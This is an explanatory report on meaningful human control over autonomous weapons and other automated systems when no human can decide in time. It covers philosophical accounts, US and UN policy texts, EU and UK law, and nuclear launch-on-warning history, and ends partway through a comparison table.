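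But a doctor or relative reads a care directive with the patient in front of them, and can notice if the patient did not foresee the situation. When there is no time for a human decision, only software applies the control directive. Patients also make choices about their own bodies, whereas people near a military target have not agreed to anything. A control directive can't make a battlefield more predictable, though it can make commanders think carefully and record who decided what.

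### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood (2026) argues that people can keep meaningful control even of a weapon they cannot supervise or recall, provided it extends their will. One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that detects heavy vehicles by radar, sound and ground vibrations. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A user who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or launch it at night when farmers are at home. The user can also add a camera, load a list of markings for vehicles it must not attack, and set it to deactivate after an hour.

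If the weapon hits a bulldozer anyway, Wood says the user controlled the weapon but not the outcome. The same is true of a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are firing from, without knowing for certain who else is inside. Wood requires users to know the weapon well enough to foresee roughly what it will do. He also excludes weapons that keep learning after launch.

With a will-offloading system, people hand over the judgment itself. Wood's main example is software that recommends targets. People who see the computer's recommendation first tend to defer to it, and anyone who always defers has no control, even if they approve every strike. By this reasoning, an officer in the loop who spends 20 seconds approving a name from a list may have less control than someone out of the loop who plans an anti-tank attack carefully and then can't call it off.

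Wood rejects the tracking condition. A thermostat cannot detect that a visitor will fall ill in a cold room, but its owner still controls it. An owner who forgets to turn up the heating has neglected a duty but has not lost control. The law also does not require weapons to respond to moral reasons, which a rifle could never do.

This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply tracking to the people, the machine and the surroundings together. A user who keeps the anti-tank weapon away from bulldozers makes the whole arrangement respond to a reason that the weapon alone cannot respond to.

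Wood is less convincing when he says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control of it and is merely using it negligently. This view keeps the shooter responsible, but a blind shot does not qualify if control must also be informed and effective. A definition that includes blind shots can help us assign blame, but not judge which weapons are safe to use.

### What people cannot settle beforehand

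In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz uses the same theory of responsibility as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven but doubts that anyone can meet its conditions with AI weapons. Schwarz argues that operators trust the computer too readily, cannot see how it reaches its conclusions, and have too little time to intervene.

The argument about time applies to people acting in the moment, so it does not rule out a careful decision made the day before. The argument about knowledge also applies to limits set in advance, because operators need long experience to learn how a system behaves and engineers keep updating the software. A commander who tested a weapon in March may be setting limits for a noticeably different one in June. Schwarz also cites the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that being able to stop a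 machine is not enough if we lack the information to know when to stop it.

Schwarz also argues that people can show mercy, even to an enemy. Commanders can set a weapon to spare certain groups, but they can't decide in advance to take pity on a particular person they haven't seen. This is a strong objection to automatic fire at people, but a weak one when the target is a missile.

Roff and Moyes accept limits set in advance as part of control, but they also want a human to apply legal judgment to each attack. Wood replies that requiring direct control over individual attacks would in effect ban anti-missile guns and the systems that protect tanks from rockets. The requirement could even rule out an ordinary warhead that splits into several parts, since nobody can foresee the exact conditions where each part will land.

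Counting attacks can also be misleading. A munition that searches for nine hours and then dives into a radar makes one attack, while a ship's gun may make six in a minute, yet the gun's targets are much easier to foresee. Roff and Moyes have a good reason for their rule, which is to prevent one order from permitting an unlimited series of attacks. Limiting how long a gun stays in automatic mode would serve much the same purpose.

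### The responsibility gap

If nobody decides at the moment of an attack, it may be unclear who should answer for it. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) defines responsibility gaps as situations in which no moral agent is responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias raised the problem in 2004 for machines that learn. If their makers and users cannot predict what they will do, it seems unfair to blame either. In 2007 Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons. He argued that the programmer did not foresee the attack, the commander did not choose the target, and punishing a machine makes no sense.

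Meaningful human control can fail even when everyone means well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will use it sensibly, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so the tracing condition fails. The Army created a similar problem before 2003 when it trained Patriot crews to trust a system with known faults.

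Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss two replies in *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*. Susanne Burri argues that a conscientious commander uses such a weapon only where they can tell its attacks will be permissible, and that a commander who uses it elsewhere is responsible for the harm. Johannes Himmelreich argues that commanders can control an outcome without choosing each target, provided they can give an order that would bring the outcome about in all relevantly similar situations, and the outcome would not happen without the order.

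Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that commanders who set limits in advance must know that the real battlefield is similar to the one they planned for, and in a crowded, fast-changing place they often won't. After a disaster, the commander could say nobody could have foreseen it, and the programmers and manufacturers could say they played only a small part. War crimes require intent or knowledge, so a court might convict no one. Making the state pay compensation would help the victims but would not punish anyone.

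Burri's reply closes much of the moral gap. Launching a weapon without knowing what it is likely to hit is wrong in itself, just as drinking before driving is. If the commander took proper care and a freak error followed, the result is an accident, as it would be with artillery. The legal gap is harder to close, because a careless commander may have had neither the intent nor the knowledge that a conviction requires. Even when it is clear who is responsible, that does not protect the people in the target area.

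### Different control for different weapons

Amoroso and Tamburrini want enough human control that a person can prevent a malfunction from causing a disaster, a person can be held criminally responsible, and decisions about people's lives come from a moral agent. How much control this takes depends on what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. They reject both a general ban on automatic fire and a general permission for it.

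Under one proposed default rule, a human would choose every target, either unaided or from a computer's suggestions. States could agree on exceptions for particular weapons and uses.

| What the human does | Where it might be enough |
|---|---|
| approves a target that the computer selected | targets that people already chose during planning; crewed targets or soldiers in places without civilians, such as the high seas or a desert |
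| can veto the computer's choice | defensive weapons that attack only objects without people in them |
| sets limits before launch, then takes no part | only if the area and time are so restricted that the choice of target clearly traces back to people |

Weapons that learn, fly in swarms or search for a long time would generally need more human control because they are harder to predict. Amoroso and Tamburrini are also wary of the British Brimstone missile, which can search for vehicles inside a box that its operator draws on the map. An early version could work only in this way. The Royal Air Force found it incompatible with its rules for Afghanistan and had it modified so that a person could mark the target with a laser.

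The model fits the common view that a gun firing at missiles is less troubling than a drone searching for vehicles. But the veto matters less here than the table suggests. If a ship's crew detects a missile too late to check it, the gun is acceptable mainly because of what it shoots at. A tank's protection system may leave no time for a veto, so it would have to qualify under the last row, as a weapon that works only very close to the vehicle.

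A strict default also has a drawback, because states would have to agree on each exception before anyone could use it. It would slow combat too, which Amoroso and Tamburrini see as an advantage. If people must choose most targets, attacks cannot happen faster than people can think, and two sides' machines are less likely to start a war that nobody intended.

### Conditions both sides could accept

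Defenders and critics of prior control have different worries, but these lead to similar safeguards. If nobody can act when the system fires, it has to be predictable, or the limits its users set will not have the effect they expect. It cannot respond to facts its sensors miss, so users have to keep it out of situations where those facts matter. They can do this by restricting it to a narrow class of targets and a limited area and duration.

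Even good limits can become unsuitable when the surroundings change, so someone needs up-to-date knowledge of the surroundings and the ability to act on it by switching the system off. Switching it off may be too slow to stop a particular shot, but it can prevent the next one. The tracing condition adds that the person in charge should understand all this and accept responsibility for it.

These conditions would not fully satisfy everyone. Wood defends some weapons that nobody can recall, though a timer that soon deactivates the weapon partly serves the same purpose as a switch. Schwarz would probably regard the conditions as a bare minimum. They are still specific enough to distinguish the following cases.

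| Condition | Emergency braking | Ship's gun on the open sea | Same gun near an airport | Munition searching for hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable system | mostly, but less reliable at night | yes, against most missiles | less so, with many aircraft about | partly; the enemy can move its radars |
| Narrow class of targets | anything in the car's path | fast objects approaching the ship | the same, but aircraft may fit | radars |
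| Bounded area and duration | a few dozen metres, a second or two | close to the ship, while switched on | close to the ship, while switched on | a wide area, up to nine hours |
| Current knowledge | from the car's sensors and the driver | from the crew and their radar | from the crew, but quickly out of date | often none after launch |
| Someone can switch it off | the driver can override it | the crew | the crew | only if there is a working link |

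Emergency braking tracks human intentions well because everyone involved wants to avoid the crash, though it still fails to detect some pedestrians at night. Responsibility can be traced to the engineers and regulators who know about these failures and decide how many are acceptable.

On the open sea, the ship's gun tracks the captain's reasons even though it cannot recognise a missile. It checks only speed and direction, but almost nothing except a missile flies fast towards a ship there. Responsibility traces to the captain who chose the mode and settings, provided the captain understands that the gun checks nothing beyond speed and direction.

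Near an airport, tracking becomes harder, even though the captain may be just as well trained and willing to accept responsibility. An airliner comes in to land at roughly 70 m/s. If the crew sets the gun to ignore anything slower than 200 m/s, it will not fire at the airliner but will still fire at a missile flying at 300 m/s. It will also ignore an attack drone flying at 50 m/s. If the crew lowers the limit to include the drone, an airliner flying towards the ship could meet every test for a target. The crew would then need to approve each shot, and would usually have time to do so against a slow drone.

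The case for counting limits set in advance as meaningful human control is weakest for munitions that search for their targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini give the example of the Harpy NG, a newer version of Israel's radar-hunting drone, which can search for up to nine hours. During that time the enemy may move a radar next to a school or hospital, and the munition would respond to the radar signal but not to the civilians nearby. A commander who knew this and launched it anyway would be responsible, so the tracing condition could be met even though the tracking condition was not. The same munition would be easier to justify if it searched for half an hour over an empty stretch of sea for the radar of a known warship.

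### How prior control weakens with time

In *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Devitt (2021) compares a weapon to an arrow. A skilled archer allows for the wind, but a gust can still blow the arrow off course. The archer's control depends on how long the arrow is in the air and what might change before it lands. Wood agrees that users must take more precautions as the distance in time and space grows.

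A simple model shows how quickly a decision can go out of date. Suppose a commander checks an area and finds nothing that would make an attack wrong. Changes that would alter the commander's mind, such as the arrival of an ambulance, happen at random at an average rate of *r* per hour. The probability that none has happened after *t* hours is

*probability that the check is still valid = e⁻ʳᵗ*

If such changes come from vehicles crossing the edge of the area, *r* is proportional to the length of that edge, so *r* would be ten times as high for an area with ten times the radius.

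| Time since the last check | Small area, one change every 10 hours | Ten times the radius, one change every hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | more than 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 10 minutes | 98% | 85% |
| 1 hour | 90% | 37% |
| 9 hours | 41% | about 0.01% |

The weapon may still avoid hitting the wrong thing after a check is outdated, but the commander no longer has good grounds for expecting it to. The actual rate at which new objects enter the area varies greatly. It may be almost zero in a desert, but near an airport where an aircraft arrives every two minutes, a check of the sky is soon worthless.

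The age of a decision should be measured from the last moment when an informed person could have changed it. If a sailor switched a gun to automatic six hours ago, but the crew has watched the radar ever since and could have switched the gun off, the decision is only seconds or minutes old. If no one has been watching since then, the decision is six hours old. For a munition without a communications link, the last chance to change the decision was at launch.

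Engineers may have programmed a car's emergency brakes years before a crash, but their decision still applies because drivers still do not want to hit pedestrians. Control set in advance therefore lasts longest where the reasons behind it rarely change. It can also last longer if someone renews it. For example, a munition could abandon its search unless an operator confirmed every half hour that the area was still clear. In the small area, the commander's check would then always have at least a 95% chance of being valid, but the attack would fail whenever jamming blocked the confirmation.

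## What do the rules require when no one can decide in time?

When no one can decide in time, the rules mostly require people to have tested the machine beforehand, limited what it can do and kept some means of switching it off. Neither American weapons policy nor the text that a UN expert group adopted in September 2026 requires a human to approve every shot. For self-driving cars, Britain has passed a law that makes a company responsible for the driving.

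### The American directive

The main American policy is the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which updates a policy first issued in 2012. Its standard is still "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, people can exercise this judgment by deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and do not have to control it manually. An article in War on the Rocks suggests dropping the language of the "loop" because it implies constant human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have.

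The directive also sets conditions engineers can test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from the operator. A drone with a jammed link could continue its attack within those limits, but it would have to end the attack once it could no longer meet them, because it couldn't get that input.

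Displays must show which actions the operator has to take and which the weapon will perform. Trained operators need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the armed services must review each weapon's legality. The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons, although automated cyber defences can act faster than guns.

### An exception for attacks that leave no time

A new autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and from three again before the military fields it. The directive drops this requirement for some defensive weapons. To be exempt, a weapon must have an operator supervising it and must protect a base, vehicle or ship that has people in it against "time-critical or saturation attacks". It may select only "materiel targets" (objects rather than people).

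This exception fits the Phalanx well, but it also covers cases where a human would have time to decide. It depends on how the military intends to use the weapon, and nobody has to show that a particular attack left no time for approval. A captain on the open sea with minutes of warning can leave the gun in automatic mode under the same exception as a captain in a narrow strait with less warning. "Materiel" also presumably includes piloted aircraft.

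A separate exception covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels on operations, and it is not limited to time-critical or saturation attacks. The Pentagon can therefore skip the senior reviews for such a weapon even if its operator would have several minutes to decide and no crew is in danger.

The exception is less clear for the fastest systems. A tank crew has no time to stop its protection system from firing at a rocket, and can only switch the system off before the next rocket arrives. If that does not count as supervision, the weapon that arguably most needs to fire automatically would have to go through the full review.

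Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the deputy secretary of defense can also waive either or both senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". The urgency concerns how soon troops need the weapon, not how quickly an operator has to respond. For example, troops might urgently need a drone that flies for an hour before it attacks. Neither the exceptions nor the waiver removes the requirements for human judgment, testing and legal review.

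Congress now requires the Pentagon to report any waiver, which is useful because outsiders know little about how the reviews work in practice. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons the policy has affected.

These provisions may soon change. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year. As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The order also calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

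Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned that a hurried revision could weaken the limits on where a weapon operates and the ability to stop it. In a letter obtained by DefenseScoop, he wrote that American forces could lose their bases in an allied country if an accident happened there, so an enemy might try to cause one. According to NDTV, the targeting doctrine of April 2026 had already concluded that AI in targeting required "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but did not provide any.

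### What the UN expert group adopted

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military gain, and take feasible precautions. If there is no time for precautions during an attack, people must take them beforehand.

Diplomats have discussed more specific rules for over ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, the treaty's expert group adopted "elements of an instrument" by consensus. These are not binding but could become part of a future agreement. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed to the text, which was not yet public.

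The table compares the group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), with what officials and campaigners reported about the later versions.

| Subject | December 2025 draft | By September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | those that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention | the same capability, but not if people have chosen the specific target or group of targets |
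| Human role | "context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "control and human judgment" |
| Targets | limits on types of target; military objects only | limits on types still in the draft on 1 September; "military objects only" gone by July |
| Duration, area and number of engagements | limits on all three, so that people can anticipate and control the effects | still in the draft on 1 September |
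| Deactivation | timely deactivation, a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism, or both | still in the draft on 1 September |
| Changes the weapon makes to its own mission | no significant changes without human intervention | missing from the adopted text, according to France |
| Legal review of modified weapons | expected for significant changes | no agreement |

According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair said hours before the adoption that whether the elements cover a system depends on what it can do, not on its purpose or main function. A ship's gun that can fire by itself would therefore be covered even if its crew approved every shot. The American exception, by contrast, depends on how the military intends to use the weapon.

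The chair also distinguished between a group of targets that people have identified, such as a particular formation, and a category of targets from which the machine chooses. The definition seems to exclude a drone whose computer only steers towards a car that a pilot has selected, but it covers a drone that searches a valley for any tank.

According to another United Nations transcript, one delegation objected to a late proposal to also consider "the moment of engagement". The delegation argued that the essential question is who chose the target, not exactly when the weapon acts on that choice.

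### No approval for every shot

The elements do not ban every weapon they cover. Under the December draft, states would have to limit the number of engagements that a weapon "can undertake autonomously", which makes sense only if a weapon may sometimes attack more than once without approval. The draft also allowed a self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanism in place of a switch, so a weapon that nobody could reach after launch might still comply.

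Delegates discussed the adopted text the following week at a meeting to prepare for the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. Italy said there that people could exercise judgment and control "directly or indirectly". Turkey had gone further before the text was adopted, saying it should not be read as requiring constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use.

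The most important provision for a weapon that leaves no time for a human decision is probably the draft's ban on using weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as IHL requires. The ban probably wouldn't cover a ship's gun used on the open sea, but it might well cover a munition that searches a populated area for nine hours. The ban was still in the July 2026 draft, but Turkey said it accepted the paragraphs worded as "must", including this one, only as restatements of each state's existing duties.

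### Cuts and objections

Austria told the September meeting that the result was well below its expectations. It said that a few delegations had introduced changes at the last minute, some fundamental, and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted the loss of ethical considerations and of guidance on how to apply human judgment and control in practice. France listed other gaps, including the details of testing and how accountability would work in practice.

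It is unclear how many of the limits on duration, area and number of engagements were kept. On 1 September, Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) urged states to keep them. When the chair presented the result a week after its adoption, he said it included measures for exercising control, but he did not list them.

The new wording, "control and human judgment", could also matter because "human" could be read as applying only to judgment, in which case an automatic cut-out might count as control. Human Rights Watch had asked for "human" to apply to both. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

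Russia welcomed the consensus but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It agreed that human control helps ensure compliance with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take. A state could then claim human control over a weapon that a commander switched on hours before it fired, whatever happened in between.

The United States praised the text, especially its paragraphs on control and judgment, but said the group had run out of time to agree on when states should review a modified weapon. This gap matters for prior control because a software update can make the limits a commander has already set unsuitable.

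### What the Red Cross would add

The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written before the last round of cuts, called the July draft a sufficient basis for negotiations and proposed two rules that go beyond existing law.

The first rule would ban autonomous weapons that people trigger by being present, coming close or touching something, and any others whose target profile represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not create a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would get these weapons. Under this rule, the Super aEgis II sentry gun could not lawfully fire at people by itself. A ship's gun could still fire at a missile, and a munition could still attack a tank with a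 crew inside, because the munition's target profile represents the tank.

The other rule would limit autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only through their use, which can change after launch. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then civilians again. A commander's earlier check stays valid longer for a tank, which remains a military object wherever it goes. The rule would also have barred the Russian drone's software from choosing a target at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since a propane tank is not military by nature.

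Neither rule would require a human to approve each shot or prevent every mistake. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was defending itself against what looked like a missile, which is military by nature. So the ICRC's rules would still depend on provisions about predictable and reliable identification, which the July draft also contained.

### Two more years of talks

The treaty's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement but the United States and Russia opposed one. The mandate says "develop" because some delegations would not accept the word "negotiate".

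The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to Anews. The UN secretary-general had wanted states to conclude one by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the missed opportunity and noted that in a UN committee the month before, 163 states had supported negotiations. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", Yeni Şafak reported.

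Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. The new mandate goes somewhat further than discussion, because the group now has to draft an instrument. But the group works by consensus, so the United States or Russia could still block a binding text in 2028. The advantage of consensus is that any rules would have the support of the states most likely to build the weapons, though those states also have the most to lose from strict limits.

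### Human oversight under European law

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (Article 14). As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output. They must also be able to stop the system safely with a button or a similar procedure.

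Article 14 does not generally require a human to approve each action. Its closest requirement applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for example by recognising their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. Lawmakers therefore wrote the requirement explicitly where they wanted human approval, and that was for a task that usually leaves time to check.

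Cars fall largely outside Article 14, though it can apply directly to AI that serves as a safety component in managing road traffic. The Act leaves cars to the EU's vehicle approval laws and requires the European Commission to take the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, into account when it writes new rules under those laws. The Commission can therefore adapt the idea of a stop button. Most drivers would press one too late to help if emergency braking activated by mistake, and the American standard FMVSS 127 forbids a switch whose only purpose is to turn emergency braking off. UN Regulation 157 may offer a better equivalent of a safe stop, since it requires a car to stop by itself if its driver doesn't respond.

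The EU AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so the human oversight requirement in Article 14 does not apply to the makers of a ship's gun. If a company sold the same recognition software to a carmaker and an army, the Act could cover only the civilian use.

In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the start of the high-risk requirements from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, they agreed to move the start from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

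### A company in place of the driver

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a car counts as self-driving only if it can drive safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A manufacturer therefore can't get a car authorised by arguing that an attentive person would catch its mistakes.

Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", normally the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives itself. The company must be of good repute and have enough money to meet its obligations. If its cars break traffic rules, regulators can order it to fix the problem, fine it, or suspend or withdraw the authorisation. A company that gives regulators false safety information, or withholds information they need, may be guilty of a crime, as may the senior managers involved.

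The government must also publish safety principles that aim to make cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard applies to the whole driving task, so a company can't meet it just by showing that its software reacts faster than a person. If nobody on board could take over, a licensed operator must oversee the journey and deal with problems such as breakdowns.

The Act would not have resolved the main problem in the Tempe crash. Uber's test car relied on an operator who was supposed to watch the road and intervene at once, so it would not have counted as self-driving, and the operator would still have had a driver's duties. The Act protects people only after a regulator has accepted that they do not need to watch the car. The government planned to bring the full system into effect in the second half of 2027.

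No comparable law makes a weapon's manufacturer legally responsible for each shot. The December 2025 UN draft places responsibility on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, with a responsible chain of command over each weapon. This is reasonable, since commanders, not manufacturers, choose where to use a weapon. But it gives weapon manufacturers less reason than carmakers have under the British Act to correct faults such as Patriot's overly broad definition of an anti-radiation missile.

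### Who may set the limits?

In 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, asked for assurances in its contract that the American military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons or to monitor Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth insisted that the company allow any use the Pentagon considered lawful. AP reports that Trump then tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude and that Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

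Elected governments are responsible for national defence, and a commander can't plan an operation around software that its supplier might restrict halfway through. This is a strong argument against letting a company switch off a weapon during a war, but a weaker one against a contract term agreed beforehand, because the Pentagon can buy from someone else. A requirement that each use be lawful rules out relatively little, since neither international humanitarian law nor Directive 3000.09 requires a human to approve each shot.

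Trump sided with the Pentagon in his June memorandum. According to a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*, contracts must ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify the AI systems the government relies on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy.

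## Does "there is no time for a human" hold when people chose the design?

Even if there is no time for a human to decide at the moment a machine acts, that can be a poor reason for designing it to act without human control. When a car is about to hit a pedestrian, an automatic system has to brake because the driver can't react fast enough. But people set the speed limit, and in many cases they could have set it low enough to give the driver time to decide.

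### The argument and its conditions

In its usual form, the necessity claim is a short argument:

1. Someone or something must perform a certain function, such as stopping a missile.
2. It must do so faster than a human can decide.
3. So no human can decide, and a machine has to.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises are true only under certain conditions. Whether anyone needs the function depends on the mission and on what happens by default if nobody decides. A ship has to stop a missile, but a drone that finds a possible target can usually fly on. The time the machine has to act depends mostly on speed and sensor range. The driver who was travelling at 50 km/h and had 0.57 seconds to start braking for a pedestrian would have had 1.88 seconds at 30 km/h.

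The argument therefore shows only that no human can decide in time given a particular mission, speed, sensor range and default action. A human might have time under a different design, just as a traveller who has to run for a train after leaving home ten minutes late might have been able to walk if they had left on time.

The conditions that leave no time for a human decision are fixed for only some of the people involved. A captain with a missile three seconds away can't change the ship's position or its radar. But the admiral who sent the ship into a narrow strait could have sent it elsewhere, and the officials who bought the ship could have chosen a different radar. A lack of time may therefore excuse the captain without excusing the admiral or the officials.

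### Four sources of hurry

Time can be short because of physics, an adversary, one's own design or competition. The curve of the Earth hides a low missile from a ship's radar, and rain lengthens a car's braking distance. An adversary can fire a rocket at a tank from 100 m away. Uber's engineers designed their test car to wait a second before emergency braking. In a competition, each side needs to be fast only because it fears that the other will be faster.

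Most real cases have several of these sources. A ship's crew may have 26 seconds because an enemy built a fast missile, because the horizon hid it, and because the navy had no radar aircraft overhead. Four questions help to separate them:

1. Who set the time limit?
2. What alternative would lengthen it?
3. What would the alternative cost, and who would pay?
4. Which error is worse, acting wrongly or failing to act?

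The third question matters because the people who save time are often not the ones who bear the risk. The fourth can be written as a rule. If *p* is the probability that the threat is real, acting now is better than not acting when

*p × harm of failing to act > (1 − p) × harm of acting wrongly*

By this rule, a car should brake even if its software is far from certain. If acting wrongly would be catastrophic, a 99% probability that the threat is real may be too low to justify acting. Extra time is valuable if it lets someone learn more about the threat.

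### Minutes to decide on nuclear war

Launch on warning means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. A human still gives the order, so the weapon is not autonomous. But officials have argued for decades about whether the president has to decide so quickly, and many of their documents are now public.

According to NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear risks, the American command system and the president would have at most 18 to 28 minutes in total to respond to a Russian missile attack, and the president would have at most 12 of those minutes to decide. *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* quotes Michael Hayden, a retired general, as saying that the system was "designed for speed and decisiveness" and not for debating the decision.

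The United States can't control the flight time of Russian missiles, but that time sets a deadline only for using weapons that the attack would destroy. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019) explains that these are mainly missiles in underground silos. The United States can detect an attack on the silos but can't move the missiles. With enough warning, bombers can fly to another base. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, so a president could order them to retaliate hours or days later.

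American officials disagreed about launch on warning from the start, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019), a nongovernmental research group. In the early 1960s, new radars were expected to give 15 minutes' warning of a missile attack. Government analysts objected that commanders could recall bombers after a false alarm but not missiles. By one account, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara angrily told a general that the United States would never launch on warning while Kennedy was president, even if it had to build 10,000 missiles to ensure that enough survived.

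By 1979 the military had nevertheless put a prompt launch option into its nuclear war plan. William Odom, a White House official, wanted to cancel it because the warning systems were not reliable enough and the missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. Another critique from the Carter administration was that a president could decide in a few minutes but "shouldn't, as a matter of policy, have to do so." Supporters thought the option would deter an attack. Under Reagan, the policy was to keep Soviet planners guessing without relying irrevocably on the option.

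### The false alarms

In 1979, someone loaded a test scenario of a Soviet attack into the American warning system, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made the system falsely show an attack. Chambers and colleagues say that staff identified every past false warning before a president had to decide whether to launch.

The best-known false alarm occurred in the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983. Tensions were high because the United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) recount in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding an early-warning bunker south of Moscow shortly after midnight. The warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. According to Physics Today, Petrov judged the warning false mainly because a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles. He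 also distrusted the satellites. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing.

The Petrov case is better evidence of what a person can add to a warning system than of a person preventing a nuclear war. Petrov knew how a nuclear war would probably begin, which was not in the satellite data. Sauer calls the human ability to catch errors like this false warning the "Petrov effect" and argues that a fully automated system would lose it. Petrov is often credited with preventing a war, which assumes that Soviet leaders would have launched on a satellite warning alone. The National Security Archive notes that Soviet strategy is largely undocumented and that one option was to ride out an attack before retaliating.

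The rule for the worse error shows why false alarms matter so much here. Suppose, for illustration, that a real surprise attack happens once in 1,000 years and a convincing false alarm once in ten. About one alarm in 100 would be real, so launching at once would make sense only if losing the silo missiles were more than about 100 times as bad as starting a nuclear war by mistake. In a crisis, a real attack is more likely, so this threshold would be lower. But the American official Paul Nitze thought launch on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" in an intense crisis.

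### How submarines remove the hurry

The Carnegie Endowment (2019), a Washington think tank, published a proposal called "decide under attack", which would let the president order a delayed response instead. An article in War on the Rocks recommends the same change, so that presidents can base the decision on evidence of an attack. War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack* adds that the United States would retaliate against a real attack anyway, so having the option of a prompt launch makes a launch more likely only when the alarm is false.

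Chambers and colleagues disagree. For a study Congress requested, they interviewed 33 experts, including retired commanders of the American nuclear forces. They recommend keeping the option because an enemy who expects to destroy the silo missiles on the ground may be more willing to strike first. Submarines also don't protect the president or the communications that carry the order, so a president who expects to lose either may still feel pressure to decide quickly.

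These disadvantages are real, but according to the study, an attempt to disarm the United States is extremely unlikely. Russia almost certainly couldn't destroy a large part of the American nuclear force unless it became much better at tracking submarines. Submarines therefore seem to provide most of the deterrence already, with prompt launch adding only a little. The study recommends better-protected communications, which would also make prompt launch easier to give up.

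The claim that there is no time for a human decision is weak here because retaliation can wait. The time pressure comes largely from a design choice, and the United States already has an alternative in its submarine-based missiles. Launching by mistake would also be far worse than losing the silo missiles.

New technology could make the time more useful without lengthening it. Agahi (2026) writes in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that AI could improve how the American warning system processes, verifies and presents information. If AI ruled out false alarms two minutes sooner, the president would have two more minutes to think about a warning that had not been ruled out. But AI could also give false confidence if its checks used the same faulty data as the original warning.

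### Five cases

Delay is not always available in the five cases below, because a gun that fires tomorrow can't stop a missile today.

| Case | Who set the time limit? | What would lengthen it? | Cost, and who pays | Worse error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car braking for a pedestrian | driver and road authority | lower speed, clearer view | drivers' time, parking spaces | failing to brake |
| Armoured vehicle, rocket from 100 m | attacker | keeping attackers further away | danger to foot soldiers | usually failing to fire |
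| Ship, low-flying missile | attacker, horizon and navy | radar aircraft, staying in open water | money, risk to aircrew, fewer places to operate | failing to stop a missile, or hitting an airliner |
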